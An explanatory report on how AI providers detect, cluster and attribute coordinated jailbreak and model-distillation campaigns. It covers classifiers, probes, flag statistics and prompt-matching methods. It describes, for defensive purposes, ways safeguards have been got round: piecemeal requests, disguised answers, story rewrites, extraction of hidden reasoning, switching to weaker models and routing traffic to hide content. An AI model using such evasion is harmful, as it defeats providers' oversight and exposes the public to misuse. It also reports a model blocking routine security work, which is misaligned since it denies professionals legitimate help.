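# Tracing coordinated jailbreak campaigns against deployed AI models

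## What a coordinated jailbreak campaign is and what a provider can see

Providers are companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that run large AI models and give people access to them through websites, apps and programming interfaces (APIs), which let a customer's own software send requests. Providers train their models, and put filters around them, to withhold material such as working malware, fraud scripts, help with weapons and sometimes the model's own intermediate reasoning. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model produce what these safeguards are meant to withhold. A coordinated jailbreak campaign is a set of misuse attempts run together for one purpose, often through many accounts.

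Campaigns can be very large. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three rival laboratories. To reach such a finding, investigators have to separate the relevant requests from other traffic, group the related accounts and identify who is using them, and they may succeed at one of these steps but fail at the next.

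### Templates, accounts, operators and named actors

A template is a reusable prompt with fixed wording and slots whose contents change from request to request. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a campaign in which the attackers added the same instruction to every request while the task varied.

An account is a login or an API key registered with the provider, usually with an email address and a means of payment attached. It need not correspond to a person. Anthropic investigated one account that had been used to help write a grant application for virus research, and found that a reseller was using it to relay requests from more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, an extortion group stole a company's API key and used it for about three weeks, so the account was in a victim's name.

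The operator is the person or group controlling the accounts, whether or not anyone knows who they are. Attribution is a judgement, made with a stated level of confidence, about which real person, organisation or state is behind a campaign. A named actor is the person, organisation or state identified in that judgement.

An invented example shows why these need separate words. Over one week, forty accounts send a model requests for fake invoices. All forty use the same template and change only the name of the supposed supplier. Three people control the accounts. One has twenty-five, another has ten and the third has five. The company that employs them pays for everything.

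The provider can find the forty accounts by comparing the text of their requests. The accounts form a cluster, meaning a group identified as similar by some method, but the text would look the same if forty strangers had copied the prompt from a forum. To trace the forty accounts to three people, the provider needs linkage, meaning evidence that the same operator controls two or more accounts, such as a shared device or recovery address. Even then, the provider might conclude that three unrelated fraudsters had bought the same template, unless it has evidence that the three work together. Connecting them to the company takes further evidence. A payment card in the company's name points towards it, but the card may be stolen, or the three may be running a private business on their employer's money.

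### Who runs campaigns, and why distillation belongs here

Some of the operators in Anthropic's September 2026 report were criminals after money, and others were hackers whom Anthropic suspected of working for governments. The report also covers companies that sell spyware, propaganda bodies run by states, and people acting alone for political reasons. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers covert influence operations, one involving a user linked to Chinese law enforcement, and scam networks that very likely operated from Cambodia. Hobbyists also trade jailbreaks for fun or for status among their peers, and a popular post can lead hundreds of accounts to use the same template without anyone coordinating them.

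Hobbyists rarely appear in the threat reports, but we can't infer much from this about how common they are, because Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it had found and says they aren't typical of misuse in general. The reports also include misuse that didn't require a jailbreak, such as the many scammers who just asked for a translation.

Competing laboratories want the model's abilities more than any particular forbidden answer. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely and legitimately distill their own models. Illicit distillation means covertly collecting a model's outputs, against its provider's terms, to train another model.

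Distillation campaigns belong with jailbreaks because the collectors are after a model's hidden reasoning. A model that works through a problem in steps produces a record of those steps, and providers hide much of it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* calls this record "protected reasoning" and warns that extracting it can help others reproduce the model's capabilities. Manipulating a model into revealing the record bypasses a safeguard, which makes it a jailbreak in the ordinary sense. A White House memo quoted by ASIS International, a professional body for security managers, accuses foreign campaigns of using "jailbreaking techniques to expose proprietary information".

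Anthropic's September report describes a laboratory that sent more than twelve thousand test requests, each trying a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the laboratory built a larger operation on the techniques that worked. A provider's records of such a campaign would show thousands of different prompts during the trial phase, then a few prompts repeated many times during the main phase. A method that looks only for repetition could therefore miss the trial phase.

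Much illicit distillation breaks a provider's terms of service without jailbreaking the model. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which any customer might write. It became suspicious only when variations arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. Distillation is relevant here because investigators trace it with the same methods as jailbreak campaigns, and because providers have published more figures about it than about most other campaigns. Those figures are the providers' own counts, and the providers compete with the laboratories they accuse. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, backed the general charge against six Chinese companies in a joint cybersecurity advisory in September 2026.

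### Three questions with separate answers

Evidence about a campaign can bear on any of three questions:

- Do these requests belong together?
- Does one operator control the accounts?
- Who is the operator?

The cybersecurity reporter Johnson (2026) describes a campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026 in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. OpenAI traced low-level activity back to 1 July. On 24 and 25 July, it saw 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users that fitted one pattern of extracting reasoning. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

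OpenAI had a definite pattern it could use to judge whether the requests belonged together. It needed one because 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts over two days, an average of four each, and four prompts would hardly make an account stand out. The company was much less sure about common control, and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related. That caution was reasonable because outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August, so more than one group could find the weakness. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working on behalf of the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

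Johnson points out that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this attribution. The company declined to share more, citing security. Outside readers therefore have a count of 15,000 users who fit the pattern, no firm conclusion about control, and only OpenAI's word on who was responsible. Nobody has shown that Moonshot controlled 15,000 accounts, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

### What a provider can observe

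A provider's advantage is that every request passes through its own systems. The table lists the main kinds of record, with a published use of each.

| Record | What it contains | How investigators have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Prompts, uploaded files, standing instructions from a customer's software | OpenAI noticed that supposed Hong Kong consultants wrote in Simplified Chinese characters, typical of the mainland |
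| Outputs | Answers and refusals | OpenAI matched generated comments to posts on X and Telegram |
| Classifier scores | Ratings from automated filters that look for dangerous content | A block by Anthropic's biology filter led to a wider investigation |
| Timing and volume | When requests arrive, and how many | Anthropic saw synchronised traffic across accounts |
| Network address | The connection from which a request or login comes | Anthropic traced logins to proxies shared with an account farm it had already banned |
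| Sign-up data | Email address, creation date, stated identity | Anthropic found a randomly generated email address on an account created shortly before use |
| Payment data | Cards and billing details | Anthropic found payment methods common to several accounts |

Some useful signals come from combining these records. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to compare a subscription's cost with its holder's usage, to look for new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and to watch for enterprise-scale volumes. Some users also reveal what they are doing in their prompts. While investigating a romance scam, OpenAI found that someone in the network had asked ChatGPT for tax advice and stated their occupation as "scammer".

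Few traces are this clear. The Hong Kong consultants were also active mostly during mainland business hours and connected through virtual private networks (VPNs), which conceal a user's location. Each of those facts is true of many innocent people. OpenAI said only that the accounts likely originated in China and did not name the operator.

### What stays out of view

A provider cannot see what happens to an answer once the user copies it elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledges this limit in the romance scam case. The scammers' inputs suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but the company could not verify either figure. Criminals may exaggerate to their bosses, so any status report they paste into a chatbot could contain inflated figures.

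A provider may know just as little about what happens after a refusal. The user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an influence operation against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The same user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. If the user hadn't shared those reports, OpenAI would have had a record of only the refused request.

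Activity on rival models is missing too. A China-based studio in Anthropic's September report ran more than twenty dating apps on which AI personas posed as people. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude wrote roughly 2.36 million messages for the personas, while another company's model suggested replies to hired workers and yet another generated profile pictures. The instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the way the apps made money from it. No provider's records held the whole scheme. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that distillers spread their work across providers and cloud platforms deliberately, to avoid detection at any one point, and that third-party services which pass on requests automatically obscure details about the user. (Proxy networks, which resell access through many accounts, add to the difficulty.)

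Some business customers also have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider does not keep the content of their requests and answers. This protects trade secrets and personal data, but it can also hide misuse. Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in regions where the company does not offer Claude. The platform sent its traffic through the United States to get around the regional block and used a zero-retention service to hide the content. Its developers also used ordinary accounts outside that service, which is probably why Anthropic learned as much as it did.

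Providers can change these terms. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for queries to its Fable model so that it can detect misuse. This gives investigators a month of material on Fable, but the requirement doesn't cover zero-retention traffic to other models.

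### The order of work

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page sets out how the company's investigators proceed, in six steps:

1. **Detect:** find concerning activity through automated tools, enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners or public sources.
2. **Investigate:** review the activity to understand what the actor was doing, and by what methods.
3. **Attribute:** work out who is behind it, "where the evidence allows".
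4. **Disrupt:** ban the accounts involved.
5. **Strengthen:** use the findings to improve classifiers, policies and product safeguards.
6. **Share:** pass on what is relevant to governments, intelligence partners and the public.

The life-science platform went through most of these. In May 2026 the biology filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. The request's content and a link to a military institute worried Anthropic enough to investigate further, and it found the platform. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relays, and informed other affected laboratories and government authorities. It did not publish the names of the institutions or countries, and said it was not claiming that the scientists intended harm.

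A provider can ban an account that breaks its rules without knowing who owns it. With proxy networks, however, Anthropic prefers to try tracing suspicious accounts to an organisation first, so that it can act against everything the organisation runs instead of banning accounts one at a time.

The work continues after the last step. The platform's operator returned within days of the May bans, and within weeks was using consumer subscriptions under new identities to develop the service. Its customers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. In September, Anthropic was still banning accounts from the same cluster as it detected them.

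## How misuse attempts are detected and chosen for investigation

Misuse makes up a tiny share of a provider's traffic, and staff can read very little of it, so they need signals that point to the conversations worth reading. Software has to produce most of these signals, but users, other companies and outside researchers also supply some.

### Classifiers

A classifier is a smaller AI model that scores text for one kind of content, such as help with biological weapons. If the score passes a threshold, the system flags the exchange and usually blocks it. Anthropic's early design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the model's answer. The developers trained both on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a set of rules about what content is harmful or acceptable.

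Testers got past the two classifiers by breaking a harmful request into pieces that looked innocent, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that judges the prompt and answer together. Hired attackers then found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, about half the rate for the older design, which had 13 in 695,000. The new classifier cost 50% more to run.

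To reduce compute, the team added a lightweight first stage that scores every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first stage can flag exchanges readily because a false positive leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The team ran the finished system in a shadow deployment for a month from December 2025, scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The first stage passed about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. It used about a fortieth of the computing power that the single classifier needed. Attackers spent roughly 1,700 hours testing the system and found one serious weakness, but no technique that got detailed answers to all eight test questions.

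The system flagged 0.05% of all queries, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how many of those were harmful. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate (the share of harmless queries wrongly flagged) can't be much higher than 0.05%. The amount of real misuse the system missed is unknown.

### Probes

The first stage is a probe, which uses little compute. As a language model processes each token (a word or word fragment), it computes thousands of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training, adds up the results and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1.

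The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues using Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the probes Google has deployed in Gemini. The table compares the probe the researchers selected with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model they instructed to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

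| Test prompts | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests | 0.7% wrongly flagged | 0.3% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless short security questions | 6.7% wrongly flagged | 14.1% wrongly flagged |
| Harmless longer security conversations | 11.5% wrongly flagged | 19.7% wrongly flagged |
| Short requests for attacks | 8.6% missed | 8.6% missed |
| Attacks built up over several turns | 26.3% missed | 13.5% missed |
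| Attacks that an AI had rewritten as stories | 42.5% missed | 20.7% missed |

Both methods wrongly flag security questions far more often than other coding requests, so these errors come largely from the subject, where defenders and attackers ask for similar things. Combining the methods helped somewhat. When the probe passed the 8% of prompts it was least certain about to Gemini, the overall error was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

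These rates also depend on where Kramár and colleagues set the threshold. They treated wrongly flagging ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as missing an attack, because real attacks are so rare. The figures for longer security conversations are rough because the test set probably held only 61 conversations, given that all the reported rates are multiples of 1/61.

Probes might also detect the jailbreak itself, whatever its subject. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026) reports distinctive patterns in the activations of several small open models when they processed jailbreak prompts. Using those patterns to interrupt one model blocked 78% of jailbreaks but also disrupted 6% of harmless prompts, which would be far too many for a commercial service.

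### Refusals, reports and tips

A model can also refuse a request without a classifier. An investigator can learn little from one refusal, but may learn more from what the user does next. Anthropic watched employees of the Chinese laboratory Zhipu try to draw out the cyber abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. When the safeguards got in the way, they gave up and switched to an older Claude model and a rival company's model, expressly because they thought the safeguards there were weaker.

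Refusals can also stop while the misuse continues. The life-science platform that Anthropic banned in May 2026 later changed its software to send biology prompts to more permissive models, so Claude never received them.

Classifiers miss some worrying work. Anthropic's biology classifier largely let through two projects on venoms and toxins, because the company had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons, and it can't reliably tell what an expert intends. Anthropic has also searched by who was asking. It reviewed 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

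OpenAI accepts reports about shared ChatGPT conversations and reviews them with automated systems and trained staff. These reports must miss a great deal of misuse, because usually only the user can see a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, the company also uses blocklists and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known material.

Other companies can see parts of an operation that the provider can't. In early 2025, OpenAI told other companies what it had learned about a romance scam on several social media platforms. Meta investigated and reported back on where the activity appeared to come from.

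A tip may describe a technique rather than a suspect. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also wrongly flags more routine coding. Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where outsiders report security flaws. Investigators can also find techniques in public sources. Kadali and Papalexakis note that jailbreak prompts circulate in online forums, public repositories and research material.

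### Why most flags are false

Suppose 100 of a provider's 10 million conversations are harmful. Its detector has 95% recall, meaning it catches 95% of the harmful ones, and a false positive rate of 0.1%. These numbers are invented, and are generous by the standard of the Gemini tests.

The detector catches 95 of the 100 harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000. About 0.9% of its flags are therefore correct (95 / (95 + 10,000)). An analyst who spent five minutes on each flag would need more than 800 hours to read them all, and would spend over 99% of that time on innocent people's conversations.

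Better recall would barely help, because only five harmful conversations go undetected. Halving the false positive rate to 0.05% would still leave about 5,000 false flags, and fewer than 2% of all flags would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

A detector like this may still be good enough for blocking, where a wrongly flagged user loses an answer and can rephrase the question. Its flags are much weaker grounds for opening an investigation, and weaker still for a ban, where a mistake can make someone lose their account.

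### Counting flags by account

Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can help a lot. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts with twenty each, and five accounts produced all 100 harmful ones. The detector would flag about nineteen of the twenty conversations on each of those five accounts.

If false flags occurred independently, about 9,900 innocent accounts would have at least one. Only about 94 would have two or more, and probably none would have three. The chance that a given innocent account had five or more of its twenty conversations flagged would be about 1.5 in 100 billion. Investigating every account with at least five flags would then identify all five guilty accounts and almost certainly no innocent ones.

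False flags aren't independent, because they depend on the work people do, and people often do the same work every day. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's classifiers to block penetration testing, in which a client hires someone to break into its systems, even though this is routine work for security professionals. *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026) quotes Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM X-Force, complaining that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related". Someone in that position could collect five false flags in a single morning.

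At the 11.5% rate in the Gemini figures for longer security conversations, an innocent researcher has about a 7% chance of reaching five flags in twenty conversations. If 1% of the 500,000 accounts belong to such researchers, about 360 of them will reach five flags, alongside the five guilty accounts. Almost 99% of the accounts chosen for investigation would again be innocent. This assumes that each researcher's flags are independent, and someone who repeats the same task will have a higher chance of reaching five.

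Providers can correct for some of this. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets vetted defenders keep using its models for work that might otherwise look suspicious, so a flag on one of their accounts should be treated as weaker evidence of misuse. Investigators can also compare an account with those of other users in the same line of work.

Flag counts also change with the classifier. SecurityBuzz's *Frontier AI Just Got a Kill Switch for Hackers* reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in about 5% of sessions at launch. Anthropic had deliberately set them to catch many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a retrained biology classifier that diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model in testing. A doctor who asked the same kinds of questions in July and August might have had many flags in the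 first month and few in the second.

Business customers pose a further difficulty because one API account may serve thousands of people. OpenAI asks these customers, but doesn't require them, to send a stable identifier for each end user so that it can tie a flag to the right person. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, also relies on customers to send the user information it uses to list potentially abusive users. Without this information, one person's misuse counts against everyone on the account or goes unnoticed among other users' harmless requests.

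Counting flags per account also fails when each account sends only a few suspicious requests, as in the campaign that OpenAI stopped in July 2026. A five-flag rule would have missed most of those users. Some monitors therefore assess groups of requests across accounts.

### Which cases come first

Even good signals flag more cases than investigators can take on. Microsoft scores potential abuse by how often harmful content appears, how severe it is and whether the behaviour looks intentional, as when someone keeps trying to jailbreak the model. If confidence in the automated review is too low, authorised employees may read the flagged material. Repeated attempts are useful evidence of intent, but a frustrated researcher will also reword a blocked question and try again.

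*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes a 0-to-100 score that Anthropic developed for people who misuse its models in cyberattacks. The score combines the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero, even for someone who has built working malware but has no known victim. Anthropic adds the factors instead so that such cases aren't overlooked.

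Guru and colleagues applied the score to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned. The number of attack techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its score (0.27). One espionage group scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used. It stood out because it had set Claude up to carry out many stages of an attack with little human direction. An investigator who started with the accounts that used the most techniques could easily have left this one for later.

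However, all 832 accounts were known offenders, and Anthropic chose them because it had detailed records of what they did. The score may rank offenders sensibly, but the study can't show how well it would separate them from innocent users.

Reports of new jailbreaks also need ranking. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4, based on how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero, regardless of the other criteria. The company's example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. This would have been serious at the time, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

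Signs of coordination can raise a case's priority for investigation even when no single request looks dangerous. Anthropic says that operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 850 per account. Many of their requests were for help with software engineering and similar tasks.

Persistence matters most when the attempts are failing. The laboratory that sent Anthropic more than twelve thousand test requests gained little from most of them. It would have ranked near the bottom by harm already done, but much higher by repeated attempts to get past a safeguard, provided that investigators could tell the requests belonged together. Anthropic says that the tests came before the larger operation, but not whether it noticed them at the time.

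## Matching prompts and tracing shared jailbreak templates

An investigator who suspects that requests from many accounts are related can start by comparing their text. With millions of prompts, this requires software that reduces each prompt to a fingerprint, a compact description of its wording, structure or meaning, and searches for similar ones. The strictest fingerprints match only identical text, while looser ones also match reworded copies but pick up more innocent prompts.

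### Exact hashes

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one character gives a completely different one. A provider can store the hash of a known jailbreak and check new prompts against it with very little computation. Two different prompts practically never share a hash, so false matches are not a concern.

Hashing a whole prompt doesn't work well for templates with slots, because the hash changes whenever the slots are filled differently. Hashing parts of the prompt separately works better. According to Anthropic's September report, operators affiliated with Alibaba ran a distillation campaign of more than 151 million exchanges, inserting one fixed prompt into each request to make Claude write out its reasoning. A hash of that fixed prompt alone would match across requests, even if the tasks differed.

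Matching only part of a prompt can be enough to find automated activity. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) cleaned up WildChat, a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's models. They looked for conversations from different users with the same first or last 50 characters, and found on inspection that most came from bots. They removed these as noise, but a provider looking for campaigns would want to keep them.

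### Overlapping word sequences

To tolerate small changes, software can break each prompt into short overlapping runs of words and measure how many runs two prompts share. Take these two:

- Write a polite email to my landlord about noise
- Write a polite email to my neighbour about noise

Each prompt has nine words, and so eight pairs of adjacent words ("write a", "a polite" and so on). Six pairs appear in both prompts. Two appear only in the first ("my landlord", "landlord about") and two only in the second ("my neighbour", "neighbour about"). The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared pairs divided by the number of distinct pairs across both prompts, which here is 6/10 = 0.6.

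Long templates with small slots score much higher. Two versions of a 500-word template that differ by one word in the middle share 497 of 501 pairs, a similarity of 0.99. Large slots lower the score. If a 100-word template comes before 1,000 words of pasted material, two versions may share only 99 of 2,099 pairs, a similarity below 0.05. An investigator who already has the template can instead measure the share of the template's pairs that occur in a prompt, which in this case would be 100%.

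Comparing every prompt with every other is too slow, since 10 million prompts would require about 50 trillion comparisons. MinHash makes each comparison faster. It uses a hash function to give every word pair a number, and keeps only the smallest number for each prompt. The two emails have ten distinct word pairs between them, and any of the ten is equally likely to get the smallest number. The emails have the same minimum only if that pair is one of the six they share. The chance of a match is therefore 6/10, the same as the Jaccard similarity, so the share of matches across many hash functions gives an estimate of the similarity.

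In a toy version, we number the six shared pairs 1 to 6 in order, the two landlord pairs 7 and 8, and the two neighbour pairs 9 and 10. The hash function multiplies each number by a constant, divides the result by 11 and keeps the remainder.

| Constant | Smallest remainder, landlord email | Smallest remainder, neighbour email | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
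| 5 | 2 | 1 | No |
| 7 | 1 | 2 | No |

Three of the five agree, so the estimate is 0.6. This is exactly right, partly by luck, because there are so few functions. With 100 functions, the estimate for these emails would nearly always fall between 0.5 and 0.7.

Locality-sensitive hashing then avoids most of the comparisons. It divides each prompt's 100 minimums into bands, for example 20 bands of 5, and compares two prompts only if all the numbers in at least one band match. If the prompts' similarity is s, the chance that a given band matches is s^5, and the chance that no band matches is (1 − s^5)^20. With b bands of r numbers each, the chance that two prompts are compared is 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

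For the two emails, this gives about 80%. At a similarity of 0.8 it gives 99.96%, and at 0.3 only 4.7%. Ten bands of ten rows would reduce the figure at 0.3 to 0.006%, which would save a lot of work but miss about a third of the prompts at 0.8.

At four bytes per number, the fingerprints of 10 million prompts take up 4 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a phone. The method can't handle thorough rewording or translation, because few of the original word pairs remain.

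### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes for a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. "Please draft a courteous note to the person I rent from regarding loud sounds" shares no word pair with the landlord email, but a good embedding model would give the two similar lists.

Harmless prompts can also be close in meaning to jailbreaks. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the embeddings of jailbreaks and ordinary prompts that people had shared online. Most of the jailbreaks lay near harmless requests for ChatGPT to play a character in a game or story, because role-play is also a common jailbreak strategy. A search loose enough to find a reworded jailbreak could therefore return many harmless role-play prompts.

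Embeddings also require more computation, since a model has to process every prompt. The Google model that Pham and colleagues used produces 3,072 numbers per conversation, about thirty times as many as the MinHash fingerprint above, and reads only the first 8,192 tokens.

### Structure and written rules

Prompts can also match in structure. *From Prompts to Templates* (2025) analysed the templates inside real applications by their components and by the type and position of their slots. An investigator could describe a suspicious prompt the same way, for example as a role for the model followed by a goal, a restriction and a slot for data. This description stays the same even if someone replaces every word. A match is weak evidence by itself because many developers arrange their prompts in that order. Labelling the parts may also require another language model.

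Analysts can also write rules by hand, such as a regular expression that matches one phrase followed within ten words by another. These rules run quickly, and a colleague can see why one matched, but somebody has to write and maintain them. Email providers faced the same problem with spam from botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers. *Spamming Botnets* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2008) describes a system that generated regular expressions from the spam itself. In three months of sampled Hotmail messages, it identified 7,721 campaigns and 340,050 network addresses of hijacked machines, with a low false positive rate.

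Simple keyword rules are much less precise. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) extracted the most common keywords from jailbreaks and from other prompts. "ChatGPT" appeared in both groups, but jailbreaks were more likely to mention "OpenAI" and "ethics". A rule that matched "OpenAI" and "ethics" would also flag a student's essay about OpenAI's ethics.

Any collection of known jailbreaks also goes out of date. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of a 2023 dataset without updating it afterwards. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining it every week on its own labels kept the miss rate at 0.3%, with a false positive rate of 0.1%, because reusable jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to keep up. A list of exact hashes would presumably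 have gone out of date faster, since it can't match a prompt that has been even slightly altered.

### Recovering a template from its variants

Piet and colleagues treat a jailbreak prompt as an exploit, the reusable wording, joined to a payload, the particular request. Investigators often have only the finished prompts and must work out which part is which. Suppose that a search has returned five:

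- Write a polite email to my landlord about noise
- Write a polite email to my neighbour about noise
- Write a polite email to my landlord about parking
- Write a polite email to my teacher about homework
- Write a friendly email to my neighbour about parking

An analyst can align the prompts word by word and, for each position, calculate the share of prompts that don't use the most common word there. The share is zero for most positions, 0.2 for "polite", and 0.6 for both the recipient and the subject. If any position above 0.3 counts as a slot, the template is "Write a polite email to my [recipient] about [subject]".

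The same idea is standard in log processing, where programs print a fixed message with different names and numbers. *Parser-Free Querying of Security Logs* (2026) scores each position for variability, also with a threshold of 0.3, replaces the variable positions with wildcards, and merges lines that become identical. Prompts are harder to match because a slot may hold anything from one word to a whole document, so the matching software must first align the passages that stay the same.

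A template inferred from a few prompts can have too many slots or too few. "Friendly" might be one person's edit or the first sign of a third slot, and five prompts aren't enough to tell. If all five had mentioned a landlord, "landlord" would have looked like fixed wording. Language models can help judge such cases by meaning, but *SCOPE* (2026) reports that a model shown a new log message beside an existing template tends to mistake differing words for slots, and so to accept false matches. To counter this, *SCOPE* has the model extract a template from each separately before comparing them.

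Recovering a template is much easier when all the samples are known to come from one source. Gizmodo's *Anti-Spam Warriors Fight Botnet With Botnet* describes how researchers ran captured spam software and worked out its template from 1,000 of its messages. Their filter blocked all the spam from that botnet without stopping any legitimate mail. An AI provider, by contrast, starts with mixed traffic and may merge two similar templates without noticing.

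Separating the wording from the slots also lets an investigator group prompts in two ways. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses a test set that combines 33 jailbreak strategies with 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts. Matching on the strategy would produce 33 groups of 313 prompts, while matching on the request would produce 313 groups of 33. Matching on the request could be useful when someone is trying out many techniques, as the laboratory that sent Anthropic more than twelve thousand different ones was, provided the underlying questions repeat.

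### The data-analyst prompt

The data-analyst prompt in Anthropic's February 2026 report begins "You are an expert data analyst combining statistical rigor with deep domain knowledge". It then calls for insights grounded in real data, rather than mere summaries or charts, with complete and transparent reasoning. Anthropic says this text approximates the prompts it saw.

A distiller would want the reasoning as training material, and an accountant would want it to check the analysis. No classifier could tell them apart from one copy of the prompt, so the evidence was the tens of thousands of variations.

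Mass repetition can have innocent causes. A company that sells a data-analysis tool might send the same instruction with every customer's question, though usually from only a few accounts. A free tool that people run with their own API keys would spread the same instruction across thousands of unrelated accounts, so an investigator should check for one before drawing conclusions. Users of such a tool would presumably ask varied questions at different times. Anthropic's case combined repetition with heavy volume in a few areas and content suited to training a model. Even so, Anthropic relied on network addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from other companies to name the laboratories behind the three campaigns. It did not cite the wording of the prompts as evidence of who had sent them.

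### How templates spread in public

The most detailed account of how jailbreak templates circulate, by Shen and colleagues, is now three years old. They collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. They identified jailbreaks by users' own tags, then checked the results by hand. Of the 15,140 prompts, 1,405 were jailbreaks.

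"Do Anything Now" looked for families of related jailbreaks by comparing every pair of its 1,405 prompts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. It linked prompts with a similarity above 0.5, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into 131 groups. This took fewer than a million comparisons, but the number grows with the square of the number of prompts, so the method would be impractical for a provider's whole traffic.

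Most templates soon disappeared. About 91% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts. These groups lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts. The larger groups lasted 208 days on average, with 24 accounts posting in seven places, and the longest lasted 280 days. Templates usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. One took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, apparently because its users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms.

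Few of the people who posted jailbreaks looked like professionals. Of the 803 accounts, 632 posted a jailbreak only once, while 28 continued posting them for more than 100 days. These figures are based on posts, so they don't measure how many people used a template after reading about it.

People who copy a template also have a reason to change it. After OpenAI strengthened ChatGPT in November 2023, the most effective prompts worked 48% of the time, but changing a tenth of their words raised that to 86%. Exact hashes would have missed every altered copy. Comparing overlapping word pairs would have worked better. If one word in ten changes at random, about 81% of the pairs survive, which makes the similarity about 0.68. The scheme with 20 bands would still compare the altered prompt with the original about 96% of the time.

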